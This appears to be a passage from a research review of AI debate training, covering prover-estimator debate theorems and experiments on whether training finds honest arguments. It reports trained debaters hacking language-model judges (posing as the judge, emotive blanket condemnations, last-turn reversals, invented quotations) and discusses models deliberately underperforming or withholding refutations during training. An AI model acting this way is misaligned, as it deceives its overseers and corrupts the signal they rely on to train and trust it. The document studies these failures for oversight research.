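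The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem that came from the earlier definition of stability. The earlier definition bounded the errors in each subclaim's conditional probability, given the draws for the previous subclaims, whereas the new one bounds the errors in its marginal probability, averaged over those draws.

The distinction matters because the old condition did not rule out an estimator whose errors coincide. Suppose the main claim requires at least four of six true subclaims to hold. If every conditional probability is off by at most 10 percentage points, three or more subclaims come out false in at most 1.6% of draws. But an estimator could make the first three false together in 10% of draws and the last three false together in another 10%. Each subclaim is then false in only 10% of draws, which limits what the prover can exploit by picking one, but the main claim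 fails in 20% of draws.

Beth Barnes, who had introduced the problem of obfuscated arguments, noted in the discussion of an earlier account, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), that the old condition was very strong. It required the error in the main claim to be smaller than the largest error in a subclaim, which excluded any argument where errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step. The corrected theorem can cover such a proof if ρ is set equal to q, but the protocol then does no better than picking subclaims at random.

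The solution to the counting problem at the start is an argument of this type, since one wrong step ruins the answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols might have debaters prove mathematical subclaims in a form a computer can check, and keep prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on several pieces of evidence.

### What the two theorems guarantee

Theorem 6.1 has two parts:

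- Completeness: Suppose that a decomposition is provable on at least a share 1 − γ of questions and ρ-stable on at least the same share. Then there is a prover policy that, on at least a share 1 − 2γ of questions, earns an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against every estimator.
- Soundness: For every prover policy, there is an estimator of limited size that holds the prover's average payoff to at most c/ρ^(d+1) + η, where c is the share of questions the prover answers correctly and η is a small permitted error.

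Theorem 6.2 combines them into a statement about Stackelberg equilibria with the prover as leader. Suppose provability and stability each fail on at most a share ε of questions, and both players are within ε/ρ^(d+1) of the best they could do. The proof then shows that the prover answers less than a share 5ε of the questions incorrectly. For ε = 0.05, the prover answers more than 75% of them correctly.

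Completeness guarantees only that a suitable prover exists among the available policies. For a neural network, the natural class of policies is everything it could compute with any setting of its weights, however far from the current one. Suppose a prover has an independent 10% chance in each round of writing a stable decomposition with correct answers. It would succeed in all four rounds in an average of one debate out of 10,000, and the theorem would still hold if the figure were one in 10²⁰.

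Brown-Cohen and colleagues come close to stating the exploration premise when they discuss unstable arguments. They argue that a prover that uses these arguments loses on average, so debate training will encourage it "to select the winning, stable decomposition". Losing makes the unstable arguments less likely, but it does not favour a stable argument that the prover has never sampled over anything else it might try next.

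### The estimator that the proof constructs

The soundness proof builds its estimator in steps, starting with one that gives all 2^q combinations of true and false subclaims the same probability. If a test based on the prover's own policy can distinguish the estimator's draws from the true answers with an average advantage of at least δ, the procedure shifts the estimator's probabilities to weaken that test. It repeats this until no such test remains, which a standard result on online gradient descent shows takes at most about 9 · 2^q/δ² corrections. No prover strategy can then gain much from the remaining errors.

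Brown-Cohen and colleagues state that this procedure "cannot be run", because each correction requires the true answers, which would take exponential computation to obtain. They use it only to show that an estimator of limited size exists. With six subclaims per round, four rounds and η = 0.0016, the limit allows about 19 billion corrections in each round. A much smaller estimator may well be enough, but the proof does not establish that.

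Debate training gives the estimator much less information than this procedure uses. The prover chooses which subclaims to pursue, and humans judge only at the end of each debate. The estimator's other rewards depend on whether its own statements are consistent. In the comments on the 2025 post, Jacob Pfau asked whether showing only that small estimators exist might be too weak a result to matter in practice.

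To get from the theorems to a trained model, the paper relies on "standard methods that converge to Stackelberg equilibria in zero-sum games", but it does not name a method with such a guarantee for language models. It advises updating the estimator several times per prover update, so that the prover always learns from debates against a near-best response. This is sensible, since a faster follower also helped in the two-by-two game. However, extra updates bring the estimator close to a best response only if the estimator samples better probabilities than its current ones.

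Brown-Cohen and Irving say the biggest empirical question is how to design a working training setup, and they suspect that the protocol as written may be too restrictive for this. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried the protocol with a small language model and report that the model did not learn the equilibrium.

### The reward gap

Brown-Cohen and colleagues address one aspect of learning, the size of the reward gap, because a tiny gap would make training impractically slow. In naive recursive debate with a randomly chosen subclaim, the gap is about 1/q^d, and it takes about q^d debates to see one that catches the flaw. In prover-estimator debate, the gap is of order 1/ρ^d, so a useful training signal takes about ρ^d debates. For q = 6, d = 4 and ρ = 2, the number of debates needed falls from about 1,296 to about 16.

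The 16 debates give a learner some signal, but the equilibrium condition in Theorem 6.2 requires far more precision. If ε = 0.05, for example, each player's average payoff must be within 0.05/2⁵, or about 0.0016, of the best it could get. Measuring an average payoff to within a standard error of 0.0016 takes about 410,000 debates if the payoffs of single debates have a standard deviation of 1, and about 37,000 if the standard deviation is 0.3. The wait of 16 debates scales as 1/p and the 410,000 as 1/Δ², so one more round of debate would double the 16 and quadruple the 410,000.

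Training does not need to measure every policy this precisely, because small advantages accumulate over many updates. A developer would need this precision to confirm that the players had reached the equilibrium, but it would not be enough, because the 410,000 debates measure only what the current prover and estimator earn against each other. The theorem's condition also covers alternatives that neither has tried.

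The figure of 16 also assumes that the prover already has a stable argument. If stable arguments with correct answers appear in one debate in 10,000, as in the earlier example, most of the delay is the wait for one. The weights that protect the honest prover also add some noise. With ρ = 2 and d = 4, a correct initial answer earns at most 1/32, while the last round can add or subtract up to 1. A learner that reinforces the whole debate according to the total would therefore learn mostly from the last round.

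### Reading success from the prover's payoff

Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that a developer can use the prover's expected payoff to tell whether training has succeeded. If the model cannot find arguments that are both stable and provable, the payoff should fall below a known threshold. In the example with ρ = 2 and d = 4, a suitable prover that is always right earns at least 0.031. If the prover is right 75% of the time, a good estimator can limit its payoff to about 0.023, plus the permitted error.

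This would be very useful, because a developer could compute the payoff without knowing any correct answers. But each range of payoffs has more than one possible explanation.

| Prover's average payoff | Possible explanations |
|---|---|
| Well below 0.031 | No stable argument exists for many questions, or stable arguments exist but the prover has not sampled them |
| Close to 0.031 | The prover is almost always right, or it is often wrong and the estimator has not learned to hold it down |
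| Well above 0.031 | The estimator makes errors that the prover has learned to exploit |

A low payoff mainly reduces usefulness. The protocol rejects arguments it cannot verify, and the developer learns that this prover's answers are unreliable. It would be a mistake to conclude that the questions themselves are unsuitable for debate.

People can overlook stable arguments too. Earlier debate experiments with humans ran into obfuscation, and Barnes considers it plausible that the honest debaters were using the wrong tactics and could have built more stable arguments from independent lines of evidence. A developer could test whether poor exploration explains a prover's low payoff by writing stable arguments by hand for some questions and checking whether a prover that uses them earns the expected payoff. If it does, poor exploration caused the low payoff on those questions.

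Barnes also doubts that the protocol helps much with the original problem. It was always possible to reject every argument that might be obfuscated, but the difficulty was doing so without also rejecting honest arguments. For the stability condition in their 2025 version, Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that stable arguments exist whenever the basic claims have enough independent evidence. They leave open how often such evidence exists in practice. Even when it does, the prover still has to find it and present it in the right form.

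A payoff close to 0.031 is a more serious problem for safety. The soundness theorem guarantees that some estimator could keep a dishonest prover's payoff low, but the payoff in training comes from the estimator that training produced. It is therefore a good test of the prover only to the extent that this estimator explored well. If the estimator missed a whole class of errors, the prover can be wrong on the corresponding questions and still reach the threshold. Training new estimators against the frozen prover might expose the problem, but they could miss the same errors.

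### Protocols that ask less of the critic

Part of this difficulty disappears if the critic's best policy is simple enough to write down. Li and colleagues achieve this for problems with the same kind of stable decomposition. In their protocol, the prover splits a claim into subclaims and states which are true. The critic then solves a small optimisation problem to measure how sensitive the agreed rule is to errors in these statements. If the sensitivity exceeds ρ, the prover loses immediately. Otherwise, the solution gives the probabilities with which the critic should pick the next subclaim.

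When a claim is true only if at least four of its six subclaims are true, and the prover calls all six true, the critic picks each subclaim with probability 1/6. If the main claim is false, at least three of the prover's statements are false, so the critic picks a false one at least half the time. After four such rounds, the judge sees a false statement with probability at least 1/16. Forty-seven debates would catch a lie with 95% probability. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that only queries human judgement as a black box can do fundamentally better. In this example, such a protocol needs at least 15 queries to be right 95% of the time.

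Because the critic does not need to identify which subclaim is false or write a persuasive refutation, a developer could program it instead of training it. That would remove the critic's exploration problem and the risk that both players learn badly together. This requires an explicit rule for how the subclaims support the main claim, which informal arguments rarely have.

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) remove the second debater. They object that debate assumes properly incentivised models of equal ability, one of which is truthful. In their protocols, a fixed verifier checks a single prover by spot-checking the human judgements behind a result. One protocol applies when the result would still hold if a small share ε of those judgements were wrong. It needs on the order of 1/ε checks, or about 20 when ε is 5%. Since the verifier does not learn, the coverage conditions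 for a single learner would apply.

Neither approach finds the stable argument for the prover. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, answering honestly is the prover's best policy on every question if it can produce a decomposition with low enough sensitivity. But a true answer with an unstable argument loses every time, while a false answer with a stable-looking argument may lose only one debate in 16. If a prover supports its true answers with stable arguments in a share s of debates and unstable ones in the rest, its true answers win a share s and its false ones up to 94%. Training can therefore push the prover towards false answers until s exceeds 94%.

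A stable honest argument earns a reward of 1, a well-constructed lie earns up to 0.94, and an unstable honest argument earns 0. These rewards resemble the three-strategy example of Mei and colleagues, where the second-best strategy took over first because it started out more common. Running 47 debates on each answer and rejecting it after any loss would widen the gap between the best two strategies, since a lie that wins 94% of debates would win all 47 only 5% of the time. But a true answer would also need a stable argument in all 47 debates. If the prover writes a new argument each time, the chance s that an honest argument is stable must still exceed 94% before true answers earn more.

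## Which strategies learners found in debate training experiments

Most experiments with debate have used already trained language models as debaters and measured whether a judge reached better verdicts. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained the models to debate, and judges then answered questions about long texts more accurately. But as Kenton and colleagues point out, the experimenters assigned each debater an answer to defend, which was wrong half the time. The debaters could therefore learn to argue better, but not to choose the honest answer.

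In most of the 2026 experiments, the proposer chooses its own answer, so the results can show which strategies training favours. How much they show about exploration depends on how often the starting model already played honestly and on what the judge rewarded.

### A critic that condemned every solution

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained the open-weight model Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct to play both proposer and critic on the harder problems in MATH, a set of competition questions. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged the solutions. In the short version of the debate, the critic replied once to the solution. In the long version, the proposer then answered the critique and the critic replied again. The researchers compared both versions with training on the judge's verdict alone, which they expected to do worst, and with training on the correct answers, which they expected to do best.

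The proposer's accuracy on held-out questions rose in every run. With the Llama judge, both versions of debate ended between the two baselines. With the untrained Qwen model as judge, the four curves were hard to tell apart, probably because this judge could classify solutions almost perfectly from the start.

The critic learned to condemn every solution in emotive language, correct or not, for example by saying that it fell short of a complete proof. In the long version, it would first agree with the solution and then attack it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. After about 50 training steps of the long version, the Llama judge's verdicts became much less accurate, mostly because it rejected more correct solutions. The same thing happened more slowly with the Qwen judge.

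The proposer could keep improving while the judge got worse because, as in the analysis by Rad and colleagues, a correct solution only has to receive more reward on average than a wrong one. Suppose the judge at first accepts 80% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones, and later, under the harsh critiques, only 20% and 5%. If 90% of solutions are correct, the judge's accuracy falls from 79% to about 28%. But a correct solution still receives 0.15 more reward on average than a wrong one, down from 0.50.

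Training removed the critic's honest behaviour because it earned less reward, so this does not look like a failure of exploration. The critic earned reward only when the judge rejected the solution. When the solution was correct, an honest critic had no real flaw to report, so a spurious objection earned more whenever it swayed the judge. Kenton and colleagues observed that their critic often conceded early in training but rarely did so by the end, even when its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions.

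The proposer's improvement is weak evidence about rare strategies, because correct solutions were probably common from the start. Kenton and colleagues think the Qwen model had already largely mastered these problems, and that Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens for this reason. Some of the gain may therefore have come from learning to fit a correct solution into the limit. The published curves also come from a single random seed. Wells and colleagues say they worked harder on the debate prompts than on the judge-only baseline prompts, and did not test the effect of telling the debaters to seek the truth.

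### Debate training at Google DeepMind

Kenton and colleagues used harder questions. Their judge answered about 66% of them correctly on its own, and the policy started slightly below that. Correct solutions were therefore common here too, but there was more room for improvement.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on held-out questions |
|---|---|
| Judge sees only the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge also sees a critique | 74.7% |
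| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge-only and ground-truth results (2.1 of 4.7 percentage points). These figures pool three judge-only runs and four debate runs, but the ground-truth result comes from only one. After the peak, judge-only accuracy declined while the reward kept rising, whereas accuracy under debate stayed near its peak. This difference matters more in practice, because a developer without correct answers would not know when to stop a judge-only run.

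Without a critic, the proposer learned to insert comments in which it posed as the judge or another debater. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Under debate, the proposer did not learn to do this, although it still took mathematical shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

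Posing as the judge was presumably rare in the starting model, so training can find and amplify some uncommon strategies. This one has an advantage over most honest arguments because it works on every question. Suppose that in 500 debates, the trick appears five times and a sound refutation appears five times. All five uses of the trick can reinforce the same habit, while the five refutations may address unrelated errors and share only a general tendency to check the work. Kenton and colleagues found that rewards from the judge carried over from training questions to new ones better than rewards for correct answers did. They offer a similar explanation, that the judge's weaknesses may vary less from question to question than the mathematics does.

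The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In preliminary runs with no length limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues report that the proposer's accuracy then collapsed. They restored the balance by penalising critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, while leaving the critic's hidden reasoning unrestricted. They think that without some restriction of this kind, debate training will probably lead to judge hacking by default.

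A word limit makes one dishonest strategy less effective, but it can also rule out honest refutations that need more space. The successful runs show what training does in a game the researchers had adjusted after seeing which strategy won. Even without knowing the correct answers, a developer could notice that a critic wins nearly every debate. It would be harder to notice that some subtle errors can't be explained within a 100-word limit.

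Even with the limit, the critic used capital letters and demanded that the judge reject the solution, though it also raised some objections to real gaps. Kenton and colleagues mostly accept this behaviour, because they would deploy only the proposer's first answer and discard the critic. They compare the critic to a defence attorney, who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. Accepting the behaviour is reasonable as long as correct solutions still earn more than wrong ones.

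Another experiment tested whether the critic was unable to be honest and useful. The researchers froze the proposer and rewarded the critic directly for labelling solutions correctly, which it learned to do reasonably well. The slow progress of critics trained to persuade the judge of the right verdict was therefore probably due more to the difficulty of getting the judge to reward their knowledge than to a lack of it.

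Elasky and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion from debate experiments without training, in which debate helped only if the judge treated the critic's position as a claim to check rather than testimony to summarise. Judges also differ widely in how they respond to debate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found that reading a debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. The training experiments discussed here all used language models as judges, so their critics might have learned different habits with human judges.

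Kenton and colleagues also checked whether the two players had stopped improving. They paired proposers and critics from checkpoints 5% of the training run apart. After about 40% of training, win rates were fairly steady and showed no clear cycles. This is evidence only of a local equilibrium, because neighbouring checkpoints probably miss the same strategies.

### Prover-estimator debate with small models

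Guan and Hou trained two copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a 1-billion-parameter model, as prover and estimator. They used questions from QuALITY, a multiple-choice test about long passages, and replaced human judgement with larger language models. They report that the agents converged to degenerate strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information.

Guan and Hou's measurements suggest that the prover stayed close to its starting strategy rather than converging to a bad one. Its average reward was mostly negative, and its KL divergence from the starting model stayed almost flat, which means that its behaviour barely changed. They note that a frozen prover would probably have produced similar results. They updated the prover only every fifth iteration, so it received about 20 updates in a run of 100 iterations, each with a penalty for drifting from the starting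 model.

The training also differed in several ways from the protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues.

| | Protocol in the theorem | Guan and Hou's training |
|---|---|---|
| Initial answer | The prover chooses it | The setup supplies a candidate answer, for example one drawn from the options |
| Estimator's reward | The negative of the prover's reward | A penalty for inaccurate probabilities, through supervised learning |
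| Prover's reward | Depends on naming the direction of the estimator's error, with weights that grow each round | Favours subclaims that the estimator misjudges and decompositions that lead to correct answers |
| Outside judgement | Only at the last step of a debate | Labels for the subclaims used to train the estimator |
| Subclaims | A rule agreed in advance connects them to the main claim | Free text, often only loosely related to the main claim |
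| Equilibrium | Both players are close to the best they could do | Neither player shows clear improvement |

These changes made the game different from the theorem's and no longer zero-sum, so the experiment does not test the theorem. But the changed game does not by itself explain the failure. The estimator's penalty for a subclaim was (y − p)², where p is its stated probability and y is 1 if the subclaim is true and 0 if it is false. On average this penalty is lowest when the estimator states the true probability, so its best strategy was still to be honest. It also received far more labels than the theorem's protocol would provide, which should have made learning easier.

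Even so, its accuracy hovered around 60%. In a sample debate from a run with a 3-billion-parameter model, the estimator stayed near 50% on every subclaim, even though it had the passage in its prompt. This suggests the models were too weak for the task or the labels were too noisy. Guan and Hou say the failure was structural and not due to scale, but they also list small models, limited computing power and shallow debates among the experiment's limitations. Their 3-billion- and 8-billion-parameter runs showed no clear learning either, but these models were still small, and the 8-billion-parameter run lasted only 120 iterations.

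Poor exploration may have contributed, but the experiment cannot show whether it did. The prover often wrote subclaims barely related to the claim they were supposed to support, and Guan and Hou did not count how often it wrote good ones. One could sample a few thousand decompositions from the starting prover, identify the stable ones and calculate the reward each would have received. If none were stable, the obstacle would be exploration or ability. If some were stable and received more reward than the others, longer training might have worked. If they received no more, the problem would be the reward.

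The failure is therefore mainly evidence that very small models do not learn this protocol in a few dozen updates. Guan and Hou's plans for future work include collecting coherent decompositions and training the estimator on them before the two players train together. This would supply some of the coverage that the theorem assumes.

### Selecting among strategies already sampled

The research group Arcadia Alignment simulated debate training without updating any model. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, which took about 52,500 calls. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, then estimated the probability that the proposer was right in each debate.

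The study applied pressure on the debaters through best-of-n selection, drawing n times from the 50 solutions with repeats allowed. If a solution's score ranks k-th from the bottom in a pool of N, its probability of selection is

(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ

The first term is the probability that no draw ranks higher than this solution, and the second is the probability that every draw ranks lower. For critiques, the method keeps the one that lowers the proposer's score most. It first evaluates each solution against the selected critiques and then selects among the solutions.

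With a pool of 50 and n = 10, the top solution's probability rises from 2% to 18%. The formula implies that no solution can become more than n times as likely, and that a solution outside the pool keeps a probability of zero however large n is. If an honest critique has a probability of 0.00073 per sample, as in the six-choice example, a pool of 50 contains it only 3.6% of the time. Reinforcement learning can reach a rare strategy in stages, but best-of-n selection keeps drawing from the same pool.

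Arcadia Alignment mostly used questions that Sonnet solved in 5% to 60% of attempts. Even at a 5% success rate, a pool of 50 solutions contains at least one correct solution 92% of the time. The study is therefore well suited to testing whether debate picks out honest answers already in the pool, but it cannot show whether training would find honest answers that the pool lacks.

On LiveCodeBench programming problems, selecting solutions more strongly by the judge's score lowered their accuracy, but adding a critic reversed this effect. On ARC-AGI-1 visual puzzles, selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points even without a critic. Selecting the most damaging critiques rather than ordinary ones made no clear difference overall.

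The critiques of individual programs show when selection helps. One program gave a wrong formula for the average number of steps a random walk needs to visit every point of a network. A weak critique tested the formula on small cases and wrongly concluded that it passed, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. A stronger critique showed that the formula fails for a network with a centre and two outer points, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

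Arcadia Alignment presents the stronger critique as a successful counterexample, but it contains an error. The formula gives 6 steps and the critique gives 4, but the correct value is 5, because the walk takes one step to the first outer point, one step back, and then three more on average to reach the other. The judge reached the right verdict from a partly wrong argument, and training on that verdict would have rewarded the faulty arithmetic along with the well-chosen test case.

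On another programming problem, even the strongest critiques contained no working counterexample, and selecting more strongly among them made the results worse. When the honest refutation is missing from the pool, selection can only favour the unsound objection that the judge finds most convincing.

Other studies found more benefit from training the critic. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that frozen critics did no better than having no critic, and concluded that proposer and critic need to learn together. Wu and colleagues (2026) also found in *RLAC* that critics trained alongside a text or code generator worked better than fixed ones. The results probably differ because best-of-n selection puts too little pressure on the proposer. Over many updates, a proposer can find a fixed critic's blind spots and exploit them on every question, whereas 50 solutions to one question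 may not include any that exploit them. Arcadia Alignment likewise suggests that optimising the critic may start to matter only once the proposer has learned to exploit an ordinary one.

### Longer debates and the last word

Arcadia Alignment concludes that deeper debates are more robust to judge hacking. Adding a rebuttal from the proposer raised accuracy further on the programming problems and puzzles. On formal proofs in Lean, the rebuttal lowered accuracy and raised the proposer's win rate, so it evidently helped to defend wrong proofs. In the experiments of Wells and colleagues, the critic did some of its worst judge hacking in the longer version of the debate, which seems to conflict with Arcadia Alignment's conclusion, although the longer debates in the two studies had different structures.

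| Experiment | Who speaks last in the longer version | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Arcadia Alignment, selection only | Proposer | Accuracy rose on programs and puzzles and fell on Lean proofs |
| Kenton and colleagues, weakened judge | Proposer | Verdicts and the proposer's accuracy held up better |
| Kenton and colleagues, standard judge | Proposer | No advantage over the shorter version |
| Wells and colleagues | Critic | The critic learned to agree first and attack at the end |

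The extra turns in Wells and colleagues' experiment gave the critic a new strategy, in which it could lull the proposer into a weak reply and then reverse its position. The critic in Arcadia Alignment's debates could not do this because it had only one turn, which the proposer could answer.

The lack of training in Arcadia Alignment's study could also explain the difference, since an untrained critic might never think of such a reversal. The experiment with the weakened judge makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. Kenton and colleagues prevented that judge from reasoning at length, and the trained critic exploited this by inventing quotations and claiming that the proposer had misread the question. Adding a rebuttal nearly restored the accuracy seen with the standard judge. A longer debate can therefore help under real training, at least when the proposer has the last word. None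 of these experiments changed only the number of turns or only the final speaker, so their separate effects are still uncertain.

### Common honesty and rare honesty

An experiment without a critic shows most clearly that coverage of honest answers is not enough. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models on grade-school maths. The only reward was a judge's opinion of each solution. Before training, the smaller model solved 33% of held-out problems and the larger one 61% when each wrote its most probable solution. With the random sampling used in training, the smaller model was right about 22% of the time. At that rate, 86% of its groups of eight solutions would have contained a correct one if all problems were equally hard.

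Wang tried 12 combinations of model and judge. Average accuracy on held-out problems did not rise by more than 4 percentage points at any stage in any of them, but the judges accepted more and more solutions wherever Wang measured this. In the worst case, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 33% to 2%, while the share of its solutions that the judge accepted rose from 62% to practically all. Many accepted solutions were fluent and almost right. In one, the model correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but then added these up to 31 instead of 41.

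Rewarding correct answers under the same training recipe raised the larger model's accuracy by 5.4 percentage points. The judge's reward was therefore the obstacle for this model, since the same amount of sampling was enough with an accurate reward. The smaller model showed no detectable gain with either reward, so the experiment does not establish what limited it. In the two-by-two game, a proposer that regularly samples honest answers can also learn to avoid them if false answers receive higher rewards.

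A convergence argument therefore needs separate evidence about how often the starting model samples honest play and about whether honest play earns more reward than the alternatives the learner will find.

| | Honest play earns more | An easier dishonest strategy earns more |
|---|---|---|
| Honest play is common at the start | Training reinforces it, as with the proposer in the DeepMind debates | Training moves away from it, as with Wang's models and the critics that stopped conceding |
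| Honest play is rare at the start | The outcome depends on exploration | Better exploration does not help unless the reward changes |

The lower left cell is the difficult case for a convergence argument. Apart from experiments in which debaters were told to underperform, these studies mostly used questions that the proposer already answered correctly fairly often. The improvement in the DeepMind experiment is good evidence that a critic can make the judge's reward more accurate, but weak evidence that debate training finds honest arguments the model hardly ever produces.

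The 45% figure has a related limitation. Ground-truth training started from the same model and could reinforce only the solutions it sampled, so its score of 77.3% is not an upper limit on what the model could learn. The policy may never have tried the correct solutions to some of the remaining 22.7% of questions. If debate training missed the same solutions, comparing the two methods would not show this.

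A more informative experiment would group questions by how often the starting model solves them, such as once in 10, 1,000 or 100,000 attempts, and report results for each group. Finding questions for the rarest group would take a lot of sampling, but only when selecting the questions. Researchers could then train one copy of the model by debate and another on the correct answers. If both copies failed on the rarest group, the likely cause would be insufficient exploration or limited ability. If only the debate-trained copy failed, the cause would more likely be the judge's reward or the opponent. The critic would need a similar test, with flawed solutions grouped by how often the critic identifies the real error, because the proposer's correct answers can be common even when the refutations needed to discourage dishonest answers are rare.

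## Learners that avoid the rewarded strategy

A critic might rarely name the real error in a solution for one of three reasons. Its training may never have taught it to look for that kind of error, such as a number counted twice. Earlier training may have made it less likely to point out errors, for example by rewarding it for agreeing with whatever it was shown. Or it may deliberately avoid naming the error during training so that training does not reinforce doing so. This is called exploration hacking, and Buhl and colleagues give the example of debaters that withhold good counterarguments they do not want humans to know about.

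If the refutation has a probability of 0.00073 in all three cases, a batch of debates looks the same in each, but the cases differ when conditions change. If the refutation is rare by accident, hints or easier questions should make it more common. If it is suppressed, the model may point out the error when asked directly but not when playing the critic. If the model avoids it deliberately, the probability depends on whether the model believes it is in training. *Exploration Hacking*, a study presented at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, concludes that deliberate avoidance is a possible failure of training for sufficiently capable models, though today's models do not pursue it on their own.

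### Rare and suppressed strategies under the same reward

Clay and colleagues used their film-quotation task to test whether it matters if a behavior is rare by accident or because it was suppressed. They fine-tuned a copy of each of four models to make the quotation less likely. None of the suppressed copies produced it in 10,000 samples before reinforcement learning, and none did afterwards. Three of the unmodified models occasionally produced the quotation at the start, and all three did so more often after training, though one rose only from 0.3% to 0.7%. The fourth and largest never produced it before or after training. Training therefore had no visible effect when the starting rate was too low to measure, whether or not the model had been suppressed.

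Partial credit had greatly helped the unmodified model on the competition problem. The suppressed copy also learned to earn partial credit, and its average reward rose to about 0.6, but it gave the right final answer in none of 128 samples. It had apparently relearned some of the steps but not the answer. This suggests that partial credit helps less when a strategy is suppressed than when it is rare, but the suppressed copy also started from a lower success rate, and this was a single problem.

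### When the sampling policy depends on the setting

Coverage theory treats the policy that generates the data as given. In Foster and colleagues' proof that coverage is necessary, the starting model gives the one good response probability ε and a default response probability 1 − ε. Sampling from this model does not change ε, so a developer could estimate it from a trial batch and work out how many samples training will need.

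A model that responds to the training process can have a different ε in training than in evaluation. Suppose a critic names the real error in 20% of debates during evaluation but in only one in a million during training. The developer would measure a coverage coefficient of 5 in the evaluation, while the coefficient for training is 1,000,000. The theorems still hold, but with the larger coefficient. Measuring coverage on the training rollouts would give the right number, but it would not show whether the model is unable to write the refutation or is avoiding it, and these problems need different remedies.

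Guarantees that training preserves coverage have the same limitation. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* proposes a way to prevent the loss of coverage that ordinary training can cause. Its algorithm still penalizes the learner for drifting from a reference model, but regularly resets the reference to the latest policy. If the learner solves each stage accurately enough, then on most questions every later policy gives the best responses at least half as often as the starting model did. If the starting model gave them one time in a million, the guaranteed rate is only one in two million. The paper's bound on the number of samples also grows in proportion to the starting model's coverage coefficient, so it is 200,000 times as large for a coefficient of 1,000,000 as for one of 5.

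The proof also assumes that the policy changes only through the algorithm's updates. If a model's behaviour depends on what it infers about its training, different prompts could change its sampling even when its weights stay the same.

### A critic trained to defer

In September 2026, Brown, Kirch and colleagues reported two experiments in which they made debaters underperform on health questions and then tested whether reinforcement learning would correct this. The first experiment trained only the critic, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A frozen proposer answered questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and lied on half of them, and the critic agreed or disagreed with each answer.

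Before reinforcement learning, the researchers had fine-tuned the critic to defer to the proposer on health questions. They used only questions that the critic could answer correctly when asked directly, so ignorance does not explain its failures. When reinforcement learning began, the critic caught 8% of the lies about health, compared with 56% for the original model. This counts as suppression by earlier training, since nothing in the setup required the critic to reason about being trained.

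The judge gave a reward of 1 for every correct verdict. When the critic accepted a lie about health, the judge gave 0 with probability c and 1 otherwise. Catching the lie therefore earned more on average, by a gap of c, at every value of c in the experiment. The last column of the table gives the number of samples needed to detect this gap, using the earlier formula 4σ²/Δ².

| Judge's strength c | Average reward for accepting a lie | Variance of that reward | Accepted lies needed to detect the gap |
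|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 36 |

With weaker judges, the critic recovered more slowly and, after 6,380 steps, was further behind a control that had the same training without the initial fine-tuning. Under the perfect judge it was still improving, catching 58%, 64% and 74% of the lies in the last three evaluations, while the control had levelled off near 90%. Each evaluation used only about 54 questions, so each figure is uncertain by roughly 12 percentage points, but the critic had clearly improved a lot from 8%.

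Brown and colleagues suspect that the weaker penalty slowed learning more than the noise did, but their experiment cannot separate the two because both explanations predict slower recovery. The variance is lower at c = 0.1 than at c = 0.5, but noise could still be the cause, because the gap shrinks faster than the noise and the critic needs more samples to detect it.

Two language models used as judges did slightly worse than artificial judges that caught the same share of lies. This may be because a language model repeats its mistakes, though the researchers did not test this. The artificial judge draws a new random number each time, so it eventually penalises deferring on every question. A language model may never penalise it on some questions, and the critic can then improve on those only through what it learns from other questions.

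Recovery was probably easier here than it would be in a full debate. The critic had only two possible verdicts, so a penalty for agreeing made disagreeing more likely even if the critic had not yet tried it. In an open-ended debate, a penalty for one vague attack may only make other vague attacks more likely. The researchers' choice of GRPO variant probably helped too, because it still updates the policy when every rollout in a group fails.

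### Improvement that did not transfer

The second experiment used self-play to train two debaters that shared the weights of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model family Wells and colleagues had used. The debaters could change their answers during the debate. The researchers first fine-tuned the model to answer all MMLU questions incorrectly. During reinforcement learning, the prompts told both debaters to keep underperforming on health questions and answer normally on everything else. The judge was either a check against the correct answers or a language model. Each run had 256 steps of 128 debates, and about 14% of the questions were about health.

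On non-health questions, the proposer's accuracy recovered towards the original model's, so the training itself worked. Recovery was much slower on health questions, and adding debate rounds slowed it further. Extra rounds slowed recovery only slightly on the other questions.

The transcripts were evidence that this was not successful resistance to training, although it looked like it. The debaters often revealed why they had chosen a wrong answer, and the judges penalised them for it. The debaters also followed the instruction less and less as training went on. The sparser reward in longer debates could explain some of the slowdown on both kinds of question, but it did not obviously explain why health questions were affected so much more.

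Brown and colleagues then varied the share of health questions in training.

| Health questions in training | With the instruction to underperform | Without the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| About 14% | Health questions recovered much more slowly than the others | Both kinds recovered quickly |
| 50% | Both kinds recovered at the same, fairly slow rate | Both kinds recovered quickly |
| None | Health questions improved very little | Both kinds recovered quickly |

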